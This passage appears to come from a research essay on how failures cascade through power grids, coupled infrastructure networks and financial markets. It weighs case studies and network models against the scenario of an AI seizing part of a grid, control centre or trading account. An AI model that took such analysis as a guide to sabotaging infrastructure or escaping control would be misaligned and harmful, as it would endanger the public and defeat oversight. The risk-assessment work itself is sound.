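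This is the best real example of how depriving operators of information can raise λ. The alarm failure kept operators from acting during the hour when the cascade was still slow, though it did not trip any lines itself. The task force concluded that the blackout was preventable. But the alarms were only one of several causes. OGJ's *Task force* (2004), a trade-press summary of the findings, lists operator error, line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, the part of an alternating current that supports voltage. An intruder who silenced the same alarms when the lines were in better order might have had no effect.

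### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 spread differently, through rising voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

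Reactive power does no useful work, but it determines the voltage. Equipment that produces it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that the amount a line produces hardly changes, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A line therefore lowers the voltage when it carries a lot of current and raises it when it carries little. If the voltage goes too high, relays disconnect power stations to protect them.

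Half an hour before the blackout, power in the Spanish grid began to oscillate. A control fault at a solar plant caused the first oscillation, and the second was a slow swing between Iberia and eastern Europe. Operators calmed the oscillations in the usual way, by reconnecting ten large lines and reducing exports to France. They also switched off some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. These measures worked, but they left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage higher.

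From 12:32 the voltage rose quickly. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting plants that had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars. Losing that absorption raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW of generation tripped near Badajoz, and within two more seconds a further 928 MW tripped across the south and west. Each loss was larger than the last, as expected with λ above 1, though some plants may have tripped independently of the earlier losses.

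By 12:33:19 the grids of Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe's, and two seconds later the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The collapse took about 90 seconds. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the demand in both countries.

In an overload cascade, as in Ohio or in the Italian blackout of 2003, each failure shifts load onto the surviving lines, so lightly loaded lines are safer. Lightly loaded lines worsen a voltage cascade, in which each failure removes a plant that was holding the voltage down. The Motter–Lai margin would have looked safe in Spain that day. An intruder could also endanger a grid without increasing its load, since Spanish operators had good reasons to reduce the load on theirs and brought it closer to collapse by doing so.

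Operators had to switch Spain's shunt reactors manually, and about 42% of the reactors' capacity was disconnected when the voltage began its final rise. Albustami and Taha, citing the panel, report that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have helped.

The blackout caused an argument about Spain's reliance on wind and solar power. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, denied that the cause was a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. It blamed poor voltage control, including by power stations that were required to provide it. The company has an interest in this explanation, because Spain's regulator has since opened a case against it over alleged "very serious" infringements. But the panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's,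 according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The panel also found that several conventional power stations had given less voltage support than the rules required, and that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood.

The fault seems to lie mainly in how Spain ran its renewable plants rather than in renewables themselves. Portugal also has many wind and solar plants, but it requires them to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that it had no voltage problem until Spain's grid brought down the Portuguese grid. Bialek adds that replacing spinning machines with software-controlled equipment introduces kinds of failure that engineers do not yet understand well.

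### What simple network models leave out

The Iberian blackout is one reason to distrust models that treat a grid as dots and lines. Hines and colleagues had already raised a broader objection. They simulated removing nodes in various ways from 40 areas of the eastern United States grid and from a standard test network. They then compared two measures based only on how the nodes were connected with the blackouts that a physical model produced. One of these measures was connectivity loss, the share of power stations that an average node can no longer reach.

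Under each method, targeted failures did more harm on average than random ones. In the physical model, removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out an average of 72% of demand, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy. But the map predicted the size of individual blackouts poorly. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, and many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than 10% caused very large blackouts. Which kind of attack was most dangerous also depended on the measure used. Hines and colleagues concluded that relying on the map alone could lead people to protect the wrong places.

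A physical power-flow model calculates where current will go. In one study's illustration, a node fails and its power takes a separate route through two other nodes instead of moving to its two neighbours, one of which then carries nothing. The study's model also trips badly overloaded lines sooner than slightly overloaded ones, and each time the grid splits, it balances generation against demand, cutting off customers where necessary. The study did not test the Motter–Lai rule itself. But that rule sends power along shortest paths, which electricity does not follow, so its figures for the western grid show that a single failure might do enormous damage but are not a forecast that it would.

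Physical models also have gaps. Hines and colleagues used the common "DC" power flow simplification, which leaves out reactive power and so could not have reproduced what happened in Spain. Albustami and Taha have since built a model that tracks the voltage at each plant's relays. In a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes, it flagged every event that caused a further trip within the time the relays took to act, but they have tested it only against other simulations. The estimates of λ from outage records avoid this problem because they require no assumptions about how power flows, but they describe one utility's past and cannot show how its grid would behave under new conditions.

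### Load shedding, islanding and black start

Grid operators have three main defences once failures begin to spread. They can disconnect some customers to save the rest (load shedding), let the grid split so that a failure stays in one part (islanding), and, if a part goes dark, restart it without outside power (black start).

Load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers, works well against an overload because it reduces the current in the lines that are still working. It also helps when too many power stations have tripped and the remaining generators slow down. The frequency of the current then falls, and automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers until supply and demand match. In Ohio in 2003, the best time to shed load was the slow first hour, but operators had to know that their lines were failing. Once the cascade had spread beyond Ohio, the automatic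 schemes did not prevent a blackout across much of the north-east.

In Iberia, load shedding worked as designed and made the situation worse. Falling frequency triggered it at 12:33:19. But customers absorb reactive power too, and disconnecting them also reduced the current in the lines, so the voltage rose further and more power stations tripped. Power Magazine reports that the schemes could also disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the homes beneath them, which removes generation when the grid is short of it. The panel recommended redesigning these defences to handle fast changes in voltage. An automatic defence can fail in this way whenever a disturbance differs from the one it was designed for, and a disturbance caused by an AI might well differ.

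Islanding worked better, at least for places outside the island. When Iberia's links to the rest of Europe tripped in 2025, Iberia lost power because it had too little generation left to meet demand, but the rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area of France near the border. In 2003 the separation of the north-east spared most of the eastern grid, and the separated region then broke into smaller islands. An island stays powered only if its generation happens to match its demand closely enough, and relays that trip within seconds of one another cannot ensure that match.

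Restarting a grid after a blackout is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. A few, such as some hydroelectric plants, can start without it. Engineers use them to power small areas, add customers and generators a few at a time, and then join the areas together. In Spain several of these attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and crews had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also supplied power. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00, and by 07:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand.

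That was much faster than the four days that some Americans waited in 2003, though the 2003 blackout was about twice as large in megawatts. The help from France and Morocco suggests that recovery depends partly on how far the failure spreads, since a grid with no working neighbour would have to rely entirely on its own black starts. In 2025, voice communications also failed at some power stations and local network companies, which slowed the restart. The panel recommended that key sites be able to communicate for at least 24 hours without public networks.

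## How failures pass between power, gas and communications networks

Power grids and communications networks depend on each other, so a fault in either can delay repairs to the other, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Worse, the two systems could bring each other down. A power failure would disable part of the communications network, that loss would cause more power failures, and so on. In the best-known model of this loop, the collapse is sudden and total, but it is much less clear that real networks behave that way.

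### A model of two networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. The nodes in A might be power stations and those in B the computers that control them. Each node in A has one partner in B, and the two depend on each other. Links join the nodes within each network at random, so A and B have different layouts.

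In the model, a node works only if it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network and its partner also works. All nodes in smaller clusters are assumed to be cut off and count as failed.

Suppose some nodes in A fail. Their partners in B fail at once. The losses also break A into pieces, and everything outside the largest piece stops working, along with its partners in B. Because B has a different layout, these losses cut off some intact nodes in B. Those nodes stop working too, and so do their partners in A, which may cut off more of A. The failures go back and forth until a round cuts off no more nodes.

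The final outcome depends on two numbers. One is p, the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and the other is k, the average number of links per node. If P is the share of nodes still working at the end, then for a single random network

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

A node has to escape the initial failure, which has probability p, and it needs at least one link to the working cluster. On average kP of its links would lead there, and in a random network the chance that none of them does is e^(−kP). In a coupled pair, the node needs such a link in A and its partner needs one in B, so the bracket appears twice:

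P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

P is on both sides of each equation because each node works only if enough others do. P = 0 always satisfies both equations, and if p is too low it is the only solution, so nothing is left working. The critical value of p is 1/k for one network and about 2.4554/k for the pair.

With four links per node (k = 4), one network falls apart after losing 75% of its nodes, and the coupled pair after losing about 39%. Solving the equations for several initial losses gives:

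| Nodes lost at first | Still working, one network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 90% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working at the critical point and loses all of them if the initial damage is even slightly greater.

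This collapse is abrupt in size, but it can unfold slowly. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of the early results, describes simulated network pairs of 128,000 nodes close to the critical point. The working cluster shrank very slowly over many rounds, then either stopped shrinking or suddenly vanished. During the slow stage, each failure causes about one more, so λ is close to 1, according to *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023). Valdez and colleagues suggest that operators could use this stage to stop a cascade with few resources. But they would first have to recognise it, and a long run of small failures might not look like an emergency.

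Buldyrev's group also found that coupled networks are more vulnerable to random failures when they have hubs, a few nodes with far more links than the rest, than when their links are spread evenly. The opposite is true of a single network. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has hardly any links, and the hub fails if that node is cut off from its own network.

### When a small loss is enough

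The table is fairly reassuring about a partial seizure. Before any failure, about 96% of the nodes in the coupled pair work, because a random network always leaves a few nodes unconnected. Losing 5% at random lowers that to 90%, so almost all the harm comes from the initial loss. An AI would have to disable nearly two in five nodes to collapse this pair, which would stretch the meaning of "partial".

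A small loss can still cause complete collapse if the networks are already near their limit. If the pair has only 2.5 links per node, the critical value of p is 0.98, so a random loss of just under 2% of nodes makes both networks fail completely. A single network with the same number of links would hold together until it had lost 60%. Earlier damage can bring a well-connected pair equally close to its limit. If a storm had already removed 38% of the nodes in the pair with k = 4, losing another 1% would make it collapse.

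Damage concentrated in one area can also spread much further than the same amount of damage scattered at random. In *Spatially localized attacks on interdependent networks*, Berezin, Bashan and colleagues (2013) modelled two square lattices covering the same area. Each node depended on a random node in the other lattice, no more than a distance r away. They randomly removed some nodes to lower the average number of links per node from four towards about three, which is typical of power grids. Then they removed all the nodes within a circle in one lattice and tracked how the failures spread.

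With some combinations of r and k, no hole of limited size spread, and with others the lattices collapsed even without a hole. Over a wide range in between, a hole below a critical radius stayed about the same size, while a larger one grew until it had destroyed both lattices. The critical radius depended on r and k but not on the size of the system, so a hole just large enough to destroy a small pair of lattices would also destroy a pair a thousand times larger. Scattered failures, by contrast, have to remove a fixed share of the nodes to destroy the lattices, so the number of failures needed grows in proportion to the size of the system.

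A hole can grow because the partners of the lost nodes all lie within distance r of it, so the second round of damage falls mostly in a ring around it. A square lattice holds together only if at least about 59% of its nodes remain. If the share remaining in the ring drops below that over a wide enough band, pieces break off, the hole gets bigger, and a new ring starts to lose nodes. The damage stays in place when r is close to zero and spreads too thinly to enlarge the hole when r is very large. The lattices were most fragile when r was just large enough for holes to spread.

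Berezin and colleagues were thinking of earthquakes and military attacks. An AI that broke into computers through shared software or stolen passwords would probably cause scattered losses, since machines with the same weakness may be anywhere. Losing a regional telephone company or a control centre that serves one area would be closer to the hole in the lattice. The model does not help estimate the critical radius in kilometres for a real region, but it gives a reason to ask where the users of a seized service are, as well as how many there are.

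### What backup power changes

Not every node in a real network depends on a node in another network. A telephone exchange with a generator can keep working through a power cut, and a power station may run for some time without instructions. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other network.

Weaker coupling made the networks harder to destroy and made their collapse gradual. In one pair of networks with 2.5 links per node, 70% of A's nodes depended on B and 60% of B's depended on A. This pair collapsed abruptly at an initial loss of about 25%. When 20% of A's nodes depended on B and 75% of B's depended on A, the critical loss was about 40%, and the working cluster in B shrank gradually to nothing. If all of B's nodes depend on A, and both networks have the same, sufficiently high average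 number of links, collapse changes from abrupt to gradual when the share of A's nodes that depend on B falls below about 21%. Failures still pass back and forth below that point, but slightly more initial damage causes only slightly more final damage.

Valdez and colleagues report that protecting the best-connected nodes by making them independent helps significantly more than protecting the same number chosen at random.

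This result depends on random wiring, however, and geography constrains how real infrastructure is wired. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) repeated the exercise with two square lattices whose nodes could have partners anywhere on the map. The lattices collapsed abruptly no matter how few nodes were coupled. When fully coupled, they fell apart after losing about 17% of their nodes, compared with 41% for a single lattice. If partners can be anywhere, then, batteries may be of little use in avoiding a sudden collapse. But Valdez and colleagues report that when every partner is within about eight link lengths, random failures produce a gradual collapse even with full coupling. Control equipment tends to be near whatever it controls, so short dependencies are probably the more realistic case.

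### Italy, September 2003

Researchers who use these models often cite the blackout that covered mainland Italy and Sicily on 28 September 2003. Havlin and colleagues attribute it to the coupling between the power and communications networks. Their maps show a single failure spreading between Italian power stations and internet servers until more than half the system has failed. The maps come from a simulation that used the real locations and powered each server from the nearest station, so they do not record what failed that night.

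The official account of the Italian blackout is *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators. At 03:01 a heavily loaded line in Switzerland discharged into a tree and tripped. Its current moved to a second Swiss line, which could bear the overload for only about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know this. Ten minutes later the Swiss control centre phoned Rome to ask Italy to cut its imports by 300 MW. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the cut was too small. At 03:25 the second line also discharged into a tree. Twelve seconds later Italy was cut off from the rest of Europe, which had been supplying a quarter of its electricity. Italian power stations began to trip, and the whole Italian system collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation.

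The blackout was an overload cascade followed by a shortage of generation. The telephones worked, but the Swiss operators asked for too little and asked late. UCTE does not include a communications network failure among its four main reasons for the blackout: a safety device that prevented operators from reconnecting the first line, a lack of urgency about the second line, unstable voltage and loss of synchronization in Italy, and tree-trimming practices.

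Communications did fail about three hours into the blackout. At 06:31, a telecommunications company's network became unavailable, and the national control centre in Rome stopped receiving data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome. From 08:50, it also stopped receiving data from Naples and Palermo. Some of these gaps lasted until 13:17. Staff had to travel to important substations in the south and operate the switches there, following telephone instructions.

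The northern grid had power again before 08:00, but Sicily did not until 21:40, more than 18 hours after the collapse. UCTE judged that the loss of data from Florence and northern Rome had little effect on restoration time, but that the wider outage further complicated the work in the centre and south. Several black starts also failed there, some switches jammed, and pumped-storage reservoirs were running low because the blackout came before they finished refilling. Nobody can say how many of the 18 hours were due to telecommunications alone.

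Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, note that communication failures reportedly made the Italian blackout longer, whereas simple coupled models imply that they made it wider. The blackout is therefore poor evidence that failures pass back and forth between networks until both collapse. It better supports the claim that harm can outlast its cause, since the loss of one system slowed the repair of another.

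### Texas, February 2021

The Texas crisis of February 2021 is a clearer case of two networks damaging each other. Gas-fired power stations supply much of the state's electricity, and many of the wells, compressors and processing plants that supply their gas run on electricity. Two US bodies responsible for grid reliability, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), published their joint investigation later that year as *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States*.

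Extreme cold froze equipment at gas wells and power stations just as people turned up their heating. With too little generation to meet demand, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering blackouts early on 15 February and eventually cut off 20,000 MW of demand, the largest deliberate disconnection in US history. Some of the blackouts cut power to gas facilities, because most of their owners had never registered them as critical customers. This further reduced gas production and the supply of fuel to power stations that could still run.

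The grid came close to a complete collapse that night. Its frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, many more generators would have disconnected automatically to protect themselves. ERCOT later reported that the grid had been 4 minutes 37 seconds from that limit. Operators prevented the collapse by cutting off customers faster than generators were failing, but those cuts also took power away from the gas network.

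More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC counted at least 210 deaths, and the Texas health department later counted 246, mostly from hypothermia. Because of these deaths, the damage was lasting in the sense used here, even though the power came back within days.

The cold, however, caused more of the failures than the loop did. Frozen equipment shut down more power stations than lack of fuel, and freezing weather accounted for about twice as much of the lost gas production as power cuts did. The cold was a common-mode failure that struck both networks at once, and their dependence on each other then made it worse. An AI that seized part of one network would not start with both already damaged. But the failure passed from electricity to gas partly through an incomplete list of critical customers, a kind of logical dependency that assessments rarely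 include.

### How far the model fits real grids

Neither blackout is a proper test of the two-network model. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the theory could not be proved on real infrastructure, because nobody can deliberately break a country's infrastructure to test it. They describe a laboratory substitute in which two superconducting networks are stacked with a material between them that conducts heat but not electricity. On its own, each network loses its superconductivity gradually as it warms. When the two can heat each other, hot spots in one create hot spots in the other, and both lose their superconductivity abruptly at the same temperature.

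The experiment shows that the model's feedback can occur in a physical system, but not that it occurs in power and communications networks. As of 2023, nobody had explored the middle range of dependency lengths, where Berezin's critical radius should appear. Studies of particular places also often have to use artificial data. For example, *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms interdependent infrastructures* simulated failures spreading between synthetic versions of the power and water networks in Phoenix, Arizona.

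A rough calculation suggests that the original model fits power grids badly. Korkali and colleagues used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines and transformers, so each node has 2.42 links on average. According to the formula, two fully coupled random networks need an average of at least 2.4554 links per node to have any working cluster, so a pair as sparse as the Polish grid would have none even before anything failed. This is a good reason not to apply the percentages in the table above to real grids, but it doesn't refute the mathematics, because the Polish grid isn't random and its control network would follow much the same routes.

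The rule about the largest cluster is also wrong for electricity, because islanding can keep a small part of a grid running and help stop a cascade. Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, state that the model cannot be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, and that the original paper mentioned those systems only as an illustration.

The model also assumes that when a component fails, its partner in the other network fails instantly. Korkali and colleagues point out that control equipment in substations almost always has backup batteries. When that equipment does fail, the substation usually keeps running without supervision, which is dangerous in an emergency.

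### When connections reduce the risk

Engineers connect the networks because a control centre that can see an overload may be able to relieve it before the line trips. The two-network model leaves out this benefit, which Korkali and colleagues added to a simulation of the Polish grid. They knocked out 5% of the grid's nodes at random and measured how often it still served at least half of its demand. Once a minute, a simulated control centre collected readings from every node it could reach and calculated the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads. The researchers then varied the share of power nodes that had a communications link.

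Korkali and colleagues tried three versions of the dependency between the networks. In the most optimistic, communications never failed for lack of power. In the intermediate version, a communications node was more likely to fail the more of its local power supply was lost. In both, adding links always made the grid safer. Adding links made the grid more fragile only in the most pessimistic version, in which the loss of a communications node immediately shut down the power node beside it. The researchers consider that version unrealistic. When they ran Buldyrev's model on the same grid, adding links always did harm.

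*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found a different kind of benefit in networks derived from connected power grids. Adding a few links between two grids cut by 70% the chance that a cascade would cover more than half of one of them, because a neighbouring grid can absorb extra load. Beyond a certain number of links, the chance rose again, partly because each grid was exposed to cascades that began in the other. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, however, either no coupling or full coupling was always best. Both studies may be right, since they are about different kinds of connection.

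The Korkali result is the stronger objection to the idea that interdependence is dangerous in itself, because its model includes how power flows and what control systems do. But the model uses the same simplified power flow, which leaves out reactive power, and its control centre acts only once a minute, while the Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds.

The simulated control centre also never sends wrong or malicious instructions. That is a reasonable assumption for storms and random breakdowns, but it may not hold during a partial seizure. Korkali and colleagues note that automation lets a cyberattack reach more of the critical equipment. If an AI controlled the centre, or only corrupted the readings it received, the links that normally stop a cascade could deliver harmful instructions to every node they reach. Once operators discovered this, they might have to disconnect the control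 network and run the grid without the protection it provided.

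## How a shock spreads through financial markets

Trouble at one financial firm can hurt others in several ways. The firm may fail to repay money it owes them. It may sell assets in a hurry, which lowers their price for everyone else who holds them. Or the traders who would normally buy may stop, so that even an ordinary sale lowers prices sharply. Unpaid debts harm only firms linked by contracts, but falling prices can harm firms that have never dealt with each other.

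### Unpaid debts

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, supplied the standard rule for tracing unpaid debts. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, including whatever other banks pay it:

payment = min(debts, own assets + payments received)

Suppose A owes B 100 but can pay only 60. B has another 10 of its own, so it can pay only 70 of the 80 it owes C. If A had paid in full, B would have had 110 and owed 80, leaving it with capital (what a firm has minus what it owes) of 30. B's capital therefore absorbs 30 of the 40 that A fails to pay, and C loses the other 10. If C has capital of more than 10, the chain stops there.

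Real debts also form loops, so what A can pay may depend on what C pays, which depends on what A pays. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one set of payments always satisfies the rule, and that under mild conditions only one does. To find it, one assumes every bank pays in full, identifies the banks that cannot, reduces their payments, and repeats until no more banks default.

The rule only passes losses along, so in the example they add up to 40, the amount A was short. But bankruptcy also costs money, through legal fees, delays and hurried sales, and this makes chains of unpaid debt much more dangerous. If B's failure cost a further 20, B could pay C only 50, and C would lose 30 instead of 10.

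A partial seizure might only delay a payment. In the payment example, if the AI held back 40 of the 100 that a healthy bank A sent to B, B could pay C only 70 that afternoon, just as if A were insolvent. The missing 40 would arrive by Friday, and nobody would lose anything if C could wait until then. But if C had its own payments to make on Wednesday, it might have to borrow or sell assets.

### Fire sales

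A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. It usually starts with leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its capital.

Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debt of 90. Its capital is 10, so its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is ten, and its lenders will not let that ratio rise. If the price of its assets falls by 2%, the assets are worth 98 and the capital is 8. At a leverage of ten, capital of 8 supports assets of only 80, so the fund has to sell 18, nine times its loss, and use the money to repay debt. A fund with the same assets and a leverage of two would have to sell only 2.

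Whether the sales grow or shrink depends on how far each one moves the price. If selling 18 lowers the price by another 1%, the fund has to sell 7.2 more, and the sales shrink from round to round. If it lowers the price by 3%, the fund has to sell 21.6, more than it sold the first time. The ratio of one round of sales to the previous one acts like λ in a power grid, and in this example it passes 1 when the first sale moves the price by more than 2.5%. One fund may be too small to move the price that much alone. But if fifty similar funds hold the same asset, they all have to sell at once, and each fund's sales lower the price further for the others.

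### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Prices can also collapse when nobody has defaulted and few people have to sell. Most sellers do not find a long-term buyer right away, so they sell to an intermediary, who holds the asset for seconds or minutes and then resells it. Many intermediaries have no duty to keep buying, and none can hold unlimited amounts.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated, and their staff gave their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

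Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Much of the trading was in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 14:30 New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 14:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

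High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 14:41 and 14:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all, many with one another. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

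Between 14:45:13 and 14:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund's program, whose selling had triggered the fall, kept selling until about 14:51. It had sold only 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the rest, more than half of its total, afterwards. This later selling didn't drive prices down because buyers had returned.

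A second crisis occurred in individual shares at about the same time. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and the fall in the index triggered those stops. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms reduced the amount they offered to buy, and a significant number left the market completely. For some shares, the only remaining offers were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, so trades went through at a penny or $100,000 a share.

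Most prices were back to sensible levels by 15:00, and the main indices closed about 3% below the previous day. More than 98% of the shares traded between 14:40 and 15:00 sold within 10% of their 14:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at least 60% away from their 14:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled all of these after the market closed.

### The dispute over the cause

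The CFTC and SEC's explanation centres on the large sale, but the sale can't be the whole cause, since the same company had sold as much before without a crash.

High-frequency traders, whom many people blamed, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, according to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. The paper examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts, and classed the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. On all four days these traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell, and they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. By 14:45 long-term sellers had sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers had bought, far more than the intermediaries would hold.

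The high-frequency traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, which partly clears them of blame. But they sold 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, when prices were falling fast. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The study is not fully independent of the official report, because the report drew on an early draft of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The main finding is also a problem for testing trading programs in advance, because a test on the calm days before the crash would have found the same behaviour.

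Another explanation is that arbitrage between markets broke down, for which Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence. A large seller in one market would then have had to rely on that market's buyers alone, which can be extremely costly. On this view, the sale did so much damage because arbitrage failed, whereas the official account emphasizes that arbitrage spread the damage to shares. Both could be true, since arbitrageurs may have spread the early fall and then stopped.

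Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in west London, may have been a third contributor to the crash. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. The spoofing count concerned a day in 2014, but the agreement also records that he was placing such orders on 6 May 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. He had traded in the same way on many other days without a flash crash, so his orders were clearly not enough by themselves to cause one.

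Most plausibly, a large, careless sale reached a market with few buyers, and ordinary trading programs then amplified its effect. An AI that had seized a trading account could make such a sale, but it would have much less control over whether buyers were scarce.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

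Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched this code on. The old code sent a customer's order to the market in small pieces and relied on a counter to stop when the order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, and the old code kept sending pieces of them after they were complete.

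The server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight had several chances to catch the error. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop orders. Since 2011 the SEC had required brokers to have controls that prevent this kind of accident, and it fined Knight $12 million in its first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

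Other traders noticed the disturbance. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. But the market as a whole did not crash. Knight was buying and selling in roughly equal amounts, and other brokers could take over its customers' orders.

Stopping the program ended the trading but did not recover Knight's losses, because most of the trades stood and Knight had made them in its own name. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Outside investors rescued it within days with $400 million, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO.

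### The UK gilt crisis, autumn 2022

The gilt crisis was a fire sale of British government bonds, known as gilts, which are among the safest assets. Many pension schemes had promised fixed incomes far into the future. To match those promises, they invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed money to buy more long-term gilts than the schemes could otherwise afford. The lenders held gilts as security and could demand more security if gilt prices fell.

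On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices dropped. Over the next few days the yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, went up by more than a percentage point. Lenders demanded more security from the LDI funds, which asked the pension schemes for cash. Many schemes needed days or weeks to sell other investments and get their trustees' approval, so the funds sold gilts. This lowered the price further and led lenders to demand more security. Bank of England staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in prices.

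On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day, although the Bank bought only about £1 billion of bonds. The selling resumed in October, and the Bank extended its purchases to inflation-linked gilts. It bought £19.3 billion in all, less than a third of what it had offered to buy, and had sold all of it by mid-January 2023.

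Higher yields made the pension schemes' future promises cheaper to fund, so many schemes were better off on paper while their LDI funds were running out of cash. Lenders' demands rose as soon as gilt prices fell, but the schemes responded slowly. In October 2023 the 30-year yield passed its 2022 peak without causing a crisis, because the funds had more time and more capital. Regulators had by then told them to hold enough to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

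### Why two of the shocks reversed

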